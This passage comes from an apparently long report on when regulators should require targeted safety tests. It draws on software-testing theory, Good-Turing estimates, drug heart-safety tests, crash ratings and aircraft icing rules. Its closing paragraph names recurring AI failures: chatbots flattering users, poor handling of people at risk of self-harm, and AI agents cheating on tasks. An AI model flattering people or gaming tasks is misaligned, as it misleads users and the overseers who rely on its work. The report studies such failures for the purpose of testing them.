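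Real runs of the same set-up differ a little, because sensors are noisy and the car never takes exactly the same line. Statisticians approximate the number of independent trials as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per set-up and ρ is the correlation between results from the same set-up. For example, if engineers do 30 runs in each of ten set-ups and ρ is 0.5, their 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. If all are clean, the engineers can rule out a failure chance above roughly 15 percent, whereas 300 independent runs would let them rule out one above roughly 1 percent.

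The engineers can fix this by changing the set-up more often. If they ran 300 different combinations of truck, angle, lighting and speed once each, they would have close to 300 independent trials for about the same track time, plus the time to move the truck. They also need to choose the combinations in roughly the proportions that occur on real roads. Otherwise they get a good estimate of how often the car fails on the track's mix of scenes, which may differ from how often it fails on a highway at night. Road trials can be repetitive too, since a fleet that passes the same roadworks every morning is mostly repeating one scene.

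### Random testing and partition testing

Software researchers have debated a similar choice since the 1970s. In *random testing*, they draw inputs from everything the program might receive. In *partition testing*, they divide the inputs into groups, for example one for each feature, and test every group. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute to two textbooks, one that called random testing "probably the poorest" method and another that recommended it for a program's final tests.

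In 1984 Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing in simulations and found surprisingly little difference. For partition testing, they divided each simulated program's inputs into 25 or 50 groups and ran one test per group. Almost every input failed in a few of the groups, and fewer than 5 percent failed in the rest. Just 32 random tests matched 25 partition tests, so random testing could easily be less work overall if the inputs were hard to divide.

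Hamlet and Taylor varied the settings of these simulations in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), and random testing was always at least 80 percent as effective as partition testing. They doubted that the model was realistic, partly because its programs failed on about 4 percent of inputs, far more than a finished product should. When they changed the model so that random tests seldom reached the groups of inputs most likely to fail, partition testing did better by comparison. They concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it directs more tests to places where failures are likely.

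Weyuker and Jeng showed mathematically in 1991 that dividing the inputs into groups and testing each one helps if the failures are concentrated in a group that gets plenty of tests. It can do much worse than random testing if the failures lie in groups that get few. Chen and Yu then proved that if testers give each group a number of tests proportional to its size, this method is never worse than random testing at finding at least one failure, wherever the failures are.

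The proof is short. Let wᵢ be group i's share of all inputs, θᵢ the chance of failure within it and θ the chance of failure overall. With n tests, group i gets n × wᵢ of them, and the chance that every test misses is

Π (1 − θᵢ)^(n wᵢ) ≤ [Σ wᵢ(1 − θᵢ)]ⁿ = (1 − θ)ⁿ

The inequality holds because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights. The right-hand side is the chance that n random tests all miss. Chen and Yu measured a group's size by how many possible inputs it contains, but the algebra is the same if wᵢ is the group's share of real use and testers draw inputs within each group as users would.

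The theorem assumes that the groups don't overlap and that testers know nothing about where the failures are. Under those assumptions, proportional allocation is the only allocation that never does worse than random testing, whatever the program, but the gain is small. In experiments that Chen and colleagues describe, on published programs with planted errors, a refined version of proportional allocation beat random testing by about 7.5 percent on average.

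A regulator with crash reports knows something about where failures occur. Suppose engineers suspect that a car often fails around emergency vehicles, which appear in 1 percent of the scenes it encounters, and they can run 100 tests. If they are right, the car fails in 20 percent of those scenes and 0.1 percent of the others. If they are wrong, it never fails in those scenes but fails in 0.3 percent of the others. The overall failure rate is about 0.3 percent either way. These figures are also invented.

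| Allocation of the 100 tests | Chance of finding a failure if the suspicion is right | Chance if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 26% | 26% |
| 99 ordinary scenes, 1 emergency scene | 28% | 26% |
| 50 of each | Over 99.9% | 14% |

A targeted test is almost certain to find a failure if the suspicion behind it is correct, but it almost halves the chance compared with a general test if the suspicion is wrong. A suspicion therefore needs to be only moderately reliable to justify a targeted test, and one based on a series of investigated crashes is more reliable than that.

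Hamlet and Taylor recommended a similar approach, "suspicion testing", in which testers concentrate on the parts of a program most likely to cause trouble, including any with a history of failure. They also considered partition testing the only way to look for catastrophic failures so rare that they might otherwise be discovered too late.

But they warned against treating a clean result as proof that a program is reliable. If one input from each of 100 groups is tested and all succeed, the tester can be highly confident only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. Showing with 99 percent confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses would take about 4.6 million successful tests drawn from ordinary use. Nair, James and colleagues (1998) took a more favourable view of partition testing in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* and disputed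 some of the earlier negative findings.

Hamlet and Taylor also thought that tests aimed at a particular kind of fault lose their significance once programmers have fixed all faults of that kind. That may be true of a program that nobody changes again, but driving software keeps changing.

### Finding faults and reducing risk

These studies mostly measured success by the chance of finding a failure. But finding a failure may not make the product much safer, because some faults hardly ever matter in use. Frankl and colleagues therefore compared methods by how often the program would fail in use after testers had repaired every fault they found.

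In their model, qᵢ is the chance that one ordinary use triggers fault i, and dᵢ is the chance that one fault-hunting test does. After T tests and the repairs that follow, the expected chance of failure in use is

Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ with fault-hunting, and Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵀ with tests that sample ordinary use.

If there is only one fault and both kinds of test cost the same, hunting is better whenever d, the chance that one hunting test exposes the fault, is greater than q, the chance that one sample of ordinary use does. If costs differ, suppose the same budget buys either T₁ hunting tests or T₂ samples of ordinary use. For small probabilities, hunting is better when d × T₁ is greater than q × T₂. In the emergency-vehicle example, one track run is 50,000 times more likely to expose the fault than one mile of driving, provided the track reproduces the road conditions. For that fault alone, the track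 is the better use of the money unless one run costs more than 50,000 miles of road testing.

Targeted testing can go wrong when a program has many faults. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare" in which testers keep repairing faults that hardly affect users while a serious one remains. In a milder example, a program has one large fault that affects 1 percent of uses and five small ones that affect 0.1 percent each. Six targeted tests have a 50 percent chance of finding each small fault but only a 1 percent chance of finding the large one. They have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one fault, but repairing what they find has only a 4 percent chance of bringing the failure rate down to 1 percent. Six tests sampled from ordinary use would have a 6 percent chance. Targeted testing still leaves a slightly lower failure rate on average, so the better method depends on whether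 the tester wants a lower average or a better chance of reaching the 1 percent target.

The better method can also change as testing continues. Another of their examples has one common fault, which targeted tests find fairly easily, and 19 rarer ones, which they almost never find. After 400 tests, targeted testing leaves a failure rate of 0.226 percent, compared with 0.250 percent for general testing, which samples ordinary use. The two methods are level at about 1,300 tests. After 10,000, the rate is 0.19 percent with targeted testing and 0.07 percent with general testing. A car developer in this position should start with the known failures and switch to general testing once the targeted tests stop finding anything.

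The model assumes that testers notice every failure and that repairs always work and never cause new faults. It also treats faults as separate and ranks them only by how often they occur, so a fatal crash counts the same as a scraped bumper. Frankl and colleagues suggest analysing each level of severity separately, which would strengthen the case for targeted tests of rare but deadly failures.

The most doubtful assumption here is that repairs are perfect. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer who knows which group of inputs a failed test came from may repair only the part of the fault within that group. If a fix works only for trucks parked straight, and half of real encounters involve trucks at an angle, half the risk remains no matter how many tests with straight trucks the car passes.

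### Estimating what the known categories miss

Regulators can write targeted tests only for failure categories that somebody has identified. They can use incident reports to estimate how much those categories leave out. If 12 of 100 incidents are each the only one in their category, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 12 percent. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

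This works because 12 of the 100 incidents each belong to a category that none of the other 99 share. Each of those 12 would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest, so it is reasonable to expect about 12% of the next incidents to fall into new categories too.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In one case, after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, there were 447 paths through the software that only one input had taken. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later it was below 1 in a million. No input had crashed the software. Because a first crash would count as something new, these figures were also upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause one. They applied only to inputs that this fuzzer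 could generate, which may differ a lot from what real users do.

For a product on sale, the sample has to come from users. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) treats each report from a trial version of software as a random draw from its users. It shows that the Good-Turing estimate of that probability is slightly too high on average, which is safer than too low when deciding whether to release the software.

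The estimate is at least as high as the true figure only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1 percent and the true figure 7.7 percent, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 57 percent of samples. A regulator who wanted a reliable upper limit would have to add a margin for chance, which would be several percentage points with only 100 incidents.

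Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also warn against using the estimate on public archives of defects. People tend to file a defect once, however many users have run into it, so nearly every defect looks rare. An archive may also mix reports from many versions of a product. Crash reports avoid the first problem if the regulator counts every crash, but they still mix versions because carmakers keep updating their software. Reporting can also be selective. Tesla's crash data mostly left out minor crashes, so an estimate based on it would be of little use for judging failures that end in a near miss. The estimate also counts each incident equally, so a 12 percent chance of a new kind of failure could mean one that dents a bumper or one that kills a pedestrian.

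### How wide should a category be?

The estimate also depends on how the regulator sorts the incidents, even though the sorting doesn't change how safe the cars are. Suppose eight of the 12 one-off incidents involved different objects in the road, such as a ladder or a mattress. If the regulator puts them into one category called "debris", only four one-off incidents remain and the estimate falls to 4 percent. If it instead splits every category into day and night, there might be 30 one-off incidents, and the estimate would rise to 30 percent.

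NHTSA's review of Autopilot is an extreme example of how the Good-Turing estimate depends on the choice of categories. NHTSA sorted 467 crashes into three groups, the smallest of which contained 111. Because no group contained just one crash, the estimated chance that the next crash would be of a new kind is zero. If someone sorted the same crashes by obstacle, angle, weather, lighting and speed, most might be unique, and the estimate would approach 100 percent.

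In Böhme's fuzzing example, too, the fuzzer had run 96.6 percent of the program's statements after ten hours, but after 12 hours it had covered only an estimated 77.6 percent of the paths it could eventually reach. A path is a particular route through many statements, so it is a much narrower category. Someone could argue for stopping or continuing the testing, depending on which figure they quoted.

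A sensible failure category is as wide as one test can represent. Hamlet and Taylor call a group of inputs homogeneous if they all succeed or all fail, so testing one is enough. Real failure categories are never that uniform, but some come closer than others. If cars that stop for a parked fire truck nearly always stop for a parked ambulance too, the two can share a category. Town and highway speeds probably need separate categories, unless one test covers the whole range.

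With categories defined this way, the Good-Turing estimate is roughly the chance that no test based on past incidents would have covered the next reported incident. The regulator should settle the definitions before counting, because a company could otherwise merge categories until the estimate looked reassuringly low. Wide categories also save less testing than they seem to, because each needs more varied trials to represent it.

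### Conditions that favour each kind of test

Targeted tests are more informative than general ones for rare situations with severe consequences, especially if past crashes suggest that the product fails in them fairly often. Engineers must also be able to reproduce whatever causes the failure. They can park a truck across a lane at night, but if they don't know why a car failed in that situation, they may leave out the detail that caused it to fail.

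Ordinary driving is usually enough to test common situations. A robotaxi that meets a traffic light every half mile gets 299 trials in about 150 miles, with more variety than a track could offer. General testing is also better when a large share of incidents are of new kinds, or when failures come from combinations nobody would think to stage, such as a car that stops correctly for a school bus and then gets a wrong answer from a remote assistant. A claim about a product's overall safety needs general evidence too, because a car can pass every targeted test and still have a dangerous fault that none of them covers.

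The two methods can also supply different parts of the risk formula. Targeted tests measure the chance of failure, p, and counts of encounters in real traffic give the exposure, e. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating a rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 events. If cars meet a stopped emergency vehicle every 50,000 miles, that means 4.8 million miles, less than a third of the distance needed for 299 trials. Any car with a camera can collect these counts, including one driven by a human, so a regulator could gather them before the new product goes on the road.

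## What happened where targeted tests became compulsory?

Regulators and raters have tried targeted tests on new drugs, cars and aircraft, and there are records of what happened after four of these tests were introduced. Only the aircraft icing test is required by law. Two drug tests come from guidance documents, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes as recommendations, but a company that omits a recommended study has to persuade the FDA that its other evidence is good enough. The car test is a voluntary rating. It is included because the same laboratory later crashed the untested side of the same models, which gives an unusually clear measure of the effect of a narrow fix.

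### Drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm

In the late 1980s, doctors began to report dangerous heart rhythms in people taking terfenadine, an antihistamine. Cardiologists had checked patients' heart traces during the drug's trials, apparently by eye or with callipers, and had seen no problem (Pater, 2005, *Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment*). At least four drugs, including terfenadine, left the market between 1997 and 2001 because of one such rhythm, torsades de pointes, which can kill (*25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR*).

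The four drugs had different uses, but all of them blocked hERG, one of the channels through which heart muscle cells release potassium to reset after each beat. Blocking it slows the reset, which lengthens the QT interval on a heart trace. This interval runs from the start of the signal that makes the heart's main chambers contract to the end of their recovery. Torsades is so rare that a trial with a few thousand patients may not include a single case, but researchers can measure a longer QT interval in a few dozen healthy people. Regulators therefore chose to test for this warning sign instead of torsades itself.

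The International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, set out the test in guideline E14. The FDA has applied it to most new drugs since May 2005. In a "thorough QT study", healthy volunteers take the new drug at a dose that produces at least the highest concentration expected in patients. They or other volunteers take a placebo, and some take moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen the QT interval slightly. To pass, the company must show with 95 percent confidence that the drug lengthens the interval by less than 10 milliseconds on average, compared with placebo. *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025) describes the method and the FDA's experience with it.

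The confidence requirement gives companies a reason to run a precise study. Suppose a drug's estimated effect is 5 milliseconds. If the standard error is 2, the upper limit is 5 + 1.645 × 2, or 8.3, and the drug passes. If a smaller study has a standard error of 4, the limit is 11.6 and the drug doesn't pass, even though the estimate is the same.

Researchers include the antibiotic to check that the study can detect its known effect. If they can't detect it, a clean result for the new drug means very little. A braking test could similarly include a car known to miss the target. If that car passed, the engineers would know their set-up was too easy.

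A drug that lengthens the heart's QT interval by more than 10 milliseconds can still reach the market, though the FDA typically asks for more heart monitoring in later trials. For example, a high dose of the painkiller oliceridine lengthened the interval by 12 milliseconds, and the drug is on sale with a limit on the daily dose.

*An Automated Platform for Assessment of Congenital and Drug-Induced Arrhythmia* reports six US drug withdrawals for arrhythmia between 1991 and 2003. No new drug had to be withdrawn for it from 2005 until at least 2021. At the earlier rate, about eight withdrawals would have been expected over those 17 years, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 in 2,500. Even at half that rate, the chance would have been only 2 percent, so luck is a poor explanation for the absence of withdrawals.

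Propoxyphene, a painkiller sold since the 1950s, left the US market in 2010, when about 10 million Americans had prescriptions for it (*Computational cardiology and risk stratification for sudden cardiac death*). The claim by Ji and colleagues that no drug has left the US market over torsades since the guideline seems to be true only of newer drugs.

The timing suggests that E14 was only partly responsible for the improvement. It applied to new drugs, and terfenadine had been on sale for more than a decade before it was withdrawn. If E14 alone had kept dangerous drugs off the market, drugs approved before 2005 should have kept failing for years afterwards, but apart from propoxyphene they mostly didn't. Companies had probably learned to avoid hERG blockers before the guideline took effect, and regulators may already have caught the worst of the older drugs. S7B, a companion guideline on laboratory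 and animal tests, was also introduced in 2005, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the human study.

### The drugs that companies dropped

The QT interval is an imprecise marker of torsades risk. Verapamil, a common heart drug, blocks hERG strongly but doesn't cause torsades, because it also blocks other channels and the effects offset each other. *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* credits hERG screening with effectively ending the approval of drugs that cause torsades, but adds that the screening also labelled harmless drugs as dangerous.

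Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs are dangerous, and a screen catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags a fifth of the 900 safe ones. It flags 275 drugs, and 180 of them, about two-thirds, are safe.

*Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations* explains that E14's human study was meant to show which drugs needed closer heart monitoring in late trials. But a company choosing between two compounds has little reason to spend years developing the one that has shown a warning sign. *Uncertainty Quantification Reveals the Importance of Data Variability and Experimental Design Considerations* reports that companies screened out many compounds because they blocked hERG or lengthened the QT interval, without checking whether they could cause torsades.

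No one knows how many of those compounds would have become useful medicines, and the papers that raise the problem give no count. Several of them promote a replacement test, so their authors have some reason to stress the old one's faults. But FDA staff also mention the concern, and the mechanism is plausible. A safety database may eventually include patients harmed by a drug on sale, but it doesn't include patients who would have benefited from an abandoned one.

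### Cheaper ways to answer the same question

Regulators have kept the 10-millisecond limit for most drugs but now accept other kinds of evidence. Since 2016 the FDA has let companies use data from early trials that already give volunteers increasing doses. Researchers plot each change in the QT interval against the amount of drug in the blood at that moment, fit a line, and use it to estimate the effect at the highest concentration patients are likely to reach. If the trial reached at least twice that concentration, the company can leave out the antibiotic, because a real effect should have been visible at that level.

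The same analysis also makes dedicated studies smaller. In the reports the FDA reviewed, it cut the median number of participants by 35 to 67 percent, depending on the design. For cancer drugs too toxic for healthy volunteers, the FDA accepts a study in patients, often without a placebo, and draws a more cautious conclusion from it.

Since 2022, laboratory and animal results have also been allowed to fill gaps in the human data. The study of nirmatrelvir, one of the two drugs in the Covid treatment Paxlovid, had only ten volunteers, and the drug's concentration reached just 1.5 times the expected maximum. The FDA accepted the study because the drug barely affected hERG in the laboratory and didn't lengthen the QT interval in monkeys.

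Ji and colleagues examined 424 study reports that the FDA reviewed between 2016 and August 2024. Dedicated studies fell from 75 percent of the reports in 2016 to 41 percent in 2023, largely because companies submitted more studies of other kinds. The number of dedicated studies stayed fairly stable. For 72 percent of the 134 dedicated studies run in 2016 or later, companies hadn't asked to use the early-trial alternative. Some drugs would not have qualified for it, but companies may also keep running an expensive test out of habit and caution after a regulator has stopped insisting on it.

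### Diabetes drugs and heart attacks

The FDA's other test was far larger because it measured the harm itself. Companies had won approval for type 2 diabetes drugs mainly by showing that the drugs lowered blood sugar. In 2007, an analysis of 42 trials suggested that one such drug, rosiglitazone, raised the risk of a heart attack by 43 percent. FDA (2018) also lists earlier warnings. In trials of muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, a little over twice the rate in the comparison groups (9 of 1,351).

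The usual trials were poorly suited to finding such a risk because they enrolled relatively healthy people. In the final-stage trials of saxagliptin, at most 13 percent of patients had a history of coronary artery disease. The trials of liraglutide excluded patients with significant heart disease.

In December 2008 the FDA asked companies testing new diabetes drugs to include patients at higher risk and to have an independent committee judge each heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death. Companies then had to compare the rates of these events with and without the drug. Before approval, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio (1 means no difference) had to be below 1.8. It eventually had to be below 1.3, which usually meant another trial after the drug was on sale, unless earlier data already met that limit (*Updates on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes*).

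The choice of limit largely determined the size of the trial. With two equal groups and d events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√d. For a harmless drug to have a 90 percent chance of meeting a limit L, the trial needs about

d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln L)²

events. That comes to 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and about 610 for 1.3. SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide before its approval, enrolled 3,297 patients and was planned to run until at least 122 events had occurred. If 2 percent of patients have an event each year (an invented rate), 610 events take about 30,500 patient-years.

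Trials of that size typically cost hundreds of millions of dollars. SAVOR-TIMI, the saxagliptin trial, enrolled 16,492 patients and followed them for a median of 2.1 years. Even in a trial that large, a drug that does some harm can meet the limit of 1.3. With 610 events, a drug that really raised the risk by 10 percent would have a slightly better than even chance of passing.

By October 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the guidance, and none showed excess cardiovascular risk on the main measure. Several drugs protected the heart. *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* lists six trials that found unexpected benefits. In one, EMPA-REG OUTCOME, patients on empagliflozin were 38 percent less likely to die of cardiovascular causes than those on placebo. Another found that canagliflozin also helped the kidneys. Doctors changed their treatment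 guidelines as a result.

SAVOR-TIMI also found a problem. Among patients on saxagliptin, 3.5 percent were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 2.8 percent on placebo, an increase in risk of about 27 percent. Saxagliptin still passed because the criteria for passing covered only heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, which were equally common in both groups. The FDA added a heart-failure warning to the label in 2016. The targeted test detected this additional risk, as a general test might, because the researchers recorded more outcomes than the criteria required.

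Rosiglitazone looks less dangerous than it did in 2007. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug after a fresh review of a large trial didn't confirm the extra heart attacks. So the agency had designed a very expensive test partly in response to a failure that may not have happened. The muraglitazar results and other warnings still gave it some reason to look for heart risks. But a series of investigated crashes is much stronger evidence of a recurring failure than a pooled analysis of trials that weren't designed to detect it.

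### Why the FDA ended the heart trials

An FDA advisory panel voted in 2018 to continue the trials with improvements. In March 2020 the FDA nevertheless withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). The FDA's main reason was that no trial had found an increased risk of heart attacks or other events caused by blocked blood flow. The panel had also advised the FDA to order trials after approval when a drug's own data showed warning signs, instead of treating every drug alike.

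The draft recommends broader evidence on safety. Before approval, final-stage trials should provide at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug, including at least 1,500 patients who took it for a year and 500 who took it for two. The trials should also include at least 500 patients with moderate to severe kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over 65. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the draft no longer recommends that every company "uniformly rule out a specific degree of risk".

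This keeps the sicker patients that the old trials included but loses much of the statistical power. Suppose 1 percent of patients have an event each year and the drug and comparison groups are the same size. There would then be about 80 events, and the upper confidence limit for a harmless drug would typically be about 1.55. That would meet the old limit of 1.8 but not 1.3.

In May 2026, more than six years later, the FDA's website still listed the replacement as a draft marked "Not for implementation". Companies have meanwhile continued to run large heart trials, because a proven benefit is valuable. On 28 August 2026 the FDA approved Mounjaro, a diabetes drug, for reducing cardiovascular risk in adults with type 2 diabetes, a use Lilly had tested in a large trial called SURPASS-CVOT (Eli Lilly, *FDA approves Lilly's Mounjaro (tirzepatide) to reduce cardiovascular risk in adults*, 2026).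 Companies might have discovered such benefits without the 2008 guidance, but probably later, because few of them had a commercial reason to look before then.

### One side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced its small overlap test in 2012. Engineers run a car at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that overlaps a quarter of the car's width, to imitate the front corner hitting a tree, a pole or another vehicle. Such a crash bypasses most of the structure that absorbs energy in a wider collision. By mid-2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

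IIHS had tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. In 2016 its engineers crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all with good ratings on the driver's side, into the same kind of barrier. In the table, intrusion is how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the cabin.

| Model | Passenger-side rating | Compared with the driver's side |
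|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Structure almost identical, but the driver dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the door hinge pillar tore off |
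| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

A lower rating doesn't always mean that the maker strengthened only the driver's side. IIHS thought the small differences in the CR-V and the Tucson could be normal variation between tests. Cars are also never quite symmetrical, and the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's side. But in four of the seven models the gap was large. Only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides when engineers removed the bumper covers. On the Forester and the CX-5, the makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side, which isn't visible.

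*Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) describes the experiment in detail. The experiment is strong evidence because each comparison uses the same model, speed and barrier, and only the side of the car differs.

IIHS also ran an older test, with a 40 percent overlap, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, to see how cars perform when they face a test on both sides. Both did well enough for a good rating, so the RAV4, the worst performer in the small overlap test, was good on both sides in the older one. Countries that drive on the left run the older test on the other side of the car, so a company selling the same model worldwide has to strengthen both sides. No other organisation ran the small overlap test.

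The narrow fix was partly IIHS's own choice. David Zuby, its chief research officer at the time, said the institute had encouraged carmakers to begin with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. If IIHS had chosen the side at random from 2012, carmakers would have had to strengthen both, but they might have redesigned fewer cars in the first few years. The trade-off was reasonable as a temporary measure, but passengers had no way of knowing that the good rating didn't apply to their seat.

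In October 2017, IIHS began rating the passenger's side with a test that is almost a mirror image of the driver-side test, with a second dummy in the passenger seat (The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017)). By April 2018, five of seven small SUVs in a new round earned a good rating, compared with one of seven in 2016, and a car needed at least an acceptable passenger-side rating to win the institute's top award (FenderBender (2018)).

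That looks like a fast response, and carmakers had known since June 2016 that a rating might be coming. But the samples are so small that an improvement at least this large would appear about one time in 20 even if nothing had changed, and the two rounds may not have covered the same models. The tests also measure damage to cars and dummies in a laboratory, so they don't show how many passengers have escaped injury.

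### From Roselawn to a rule on freezing drizzle

On 31 October 1994, an ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, was in a holding pattern near Roselawn, Indiana, when it suddenly rolled and crashed, killing all 68 people on board. Investigators found that freezing drizzle had built a ridge of ice on top of the wing, behind the inflatable strips that break ice off the front edge and just ahead of the ailerons, the hinged panels that control roll.

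Aircraft makers already had to show that their designs could fly safely in icing, but only in clouds with small droplets. Bigger drops strike farther back and freeze where the wing has no ice protection. As with the 25 mph braking tests, the required test covered the right kind of danger, but its range did not include the conditions in the accident.

The FAA took 20 years to extend that range. In 1996 the NTSB asked it to add freezing drizzle and freezing rain to the certification conditions, replacing two recommendations from 1981. The FAA gave the work to an advisory committee in December 1997. It published its proposal, *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase*, in June 2010 and the final rule in November 2014.

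More than 12 of the 20 years passed between the assignment and the proposal. The committee's working group first had to specify how large the drops are, how much water they carry, and the temperatures and distances over which they occur. NASA and the Canadian government flew research aircraft through icing clouds to measure these conditions. The group couldn't use the University of Wyoming's measurements to set the water content, because the university's aircraft lacked the probes needed to tell water drops from ice crystals. The group also failed to agree on which aircraft the rule should cover.

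Test equipment was another obstacle. Boeing told the FAA that the tools for showing compliance didn't exist yet, and that makers would have to overdesign their aircraft, build new wind tunnels or search for rare weather. The FAA replied in its final rule, *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2014), that existing tunnels could simulate freezing drizzle reasonably well. It conceded that few proven tools were available for freezing rain and that makers would have to rely partly on engineering judgement. It didn't require test flights in natural large drops. An approval for freezing rain may therefore rest on weaker evidence than the rule's detailed definition of the weather suggests.

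These difficulties explain only part of the delay. Three years passed before the FAA assigned the work, and more than four passed between the proposal and the final rule. The FAA could also have dealt with freezing drizzle first and left freezing rain until the tools improved. Bombardier, another aircraft maker, made a similar suggestion, asking for gradual changes that kept pace with the technology. In the meantime, the FAA relied on airworthiness directives that required pilots of certain aircraft to leave icing when they saw signs of severe conditions.

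FAA's *Supercooled large drop icing conditions* (2022) sets out three ways to comply with the rule. Makers can show that the aircraft detects large drops and can then leave all icing safely, that it can operate safely in some large-drop icing conditions and leave the rest, or that it can fly safely in all of them. A maker that can't pass the full test can therefore accept a limit on where the aircraft flies. This resembles the NTSB's suggestion that hands-free driving systems should have speed limits based on what they can detect.

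These requirements apply only to aircraft with a maximum takeoff weight below 60,000 pounds or with controls that transmit air forces on the wing and tail panels back to the pilot's stick. The FAA left out heavier aircraft because none had had an accident or incident linked to large drops, and including them was expected to cost more than it saved. The NTSB, European and Canadian regulators and a pilots' union objected. Critics argued that the danger depends partly on the size of the wing and control panels, and that weight is a poor proxy for that size. They were probably right about the physics, but the clean accident record is also evidence, and the FAA can still set special conditions for an unusual large design.

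The FAA estimated that the whole rule, which also covers engines and ice crystals, would cost $61 million and bring benefits of $583 million. Preventing seven deaths would be enough to justify it. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the costs to $42 million and the benefits to $127 million. The benefits shrink more because most of them lie decades ahead. The rule applies to designs submitted for approval after it took effect, so airlines can keep flying the ATR 72 under the older requirements.

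All these figures are forecasts. The large-drop conditions were still in force in August 2026 (eCFR's *Appendix O to Part 25* (2026)), but there seems to be no published measurement of the accidents they have prevented. There may not be one for many years, because crashes of this kind are so rare and the fleet changes slowly.

### What the tests can take credit for

| Test | Time from warning to test | Best-supported result | Main cost |
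|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm | More than 15 years from the first terfenadine reports | Identifies drugs that lengthen the QT interval | An unknown number of abandoned compounds |
| Diabetes and heart risk | 19 months from the rosiglitazone analysis | Found heart benefits and a heart-failure risk | Trials with thousands of patients each |
| Passenger-side overlap | 16 months from the 2016 results | More good ratings in the laboratory | Redesigned structures |
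| Large freezing drops | 20 years from the Roselawn crash | None measured so far | $61 million, by the FAA's forecast |

In the two fast cases, IIHS and the FDA reused methods that already worked. IIHS moved its barrier to the other side of the car, and the FDA asked for a larger version of an ordinary clinical trial. The icing group, by contrast, had to describe a kind of weather that nobody had measured well enough. A stopped-vehicle test at highway speed looks more like the fast cases, because engineers already have the track, the dummy vehicle and the robot driver.

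The effect of each rule is partly a guess, because no regulator required its test for a random half of products and compared them with the other half. The findings about individual products are much more certain. Of the 424 heart-rhythm reports, 70 involved drugs that lengthened the QT interval, and doctors might not otherwise have known about some of these effects. Patients in the diabetes trials were randomly assigned to receive the drug or not, so the benefits of empagliflozin and the heart failures on saxagliptin are well established.

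The eight clean diabetes trials are harder to interpret because they fit two explanations. New diabetes drugs may seldom harm the heart, in which case the FDA was requiring tests for a rare problem. Or companies may have dropped risky compounds early because they knew a large trial was coming, in which case the requirement was working. Eight trials is also a small sample: even if 31 percent of new drugs would fail, eight in a row would pass about one time in 20. The evidence is weaker still because several of the eight drugs tested belong to the same few families.

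This makes it difficult to know when to stop requiring a test. The FDA dropped the heart trials after 11 years because they kept finding no added heart risk, but it would have seen the same results if the trials had been deterring companies from developing dangerous drugs. For the QT test, the FDA kept the limit but accepted cheaper evidence. This costs companies more than abolishing the test would, but someone still has to review a drug that slows the heart's reset before patients take it.

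## Which AI model failures recur, and can a test be written for them?

Users and researchers keep reporting some of the same failures in AI models. Before requiring a test for one, a regulator would want to know whether it occurs in models from several developers, whether testers can agree on what counts as an instance, and whether a model that passes also behaves well in ordinary use. Three failures clearly meet the first condition, but the other two conditions are harder to meet. The three failures are chatbots flattering their users, chatbots responding badly to people at risk of self-harm, and cheating by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, often without supervision.

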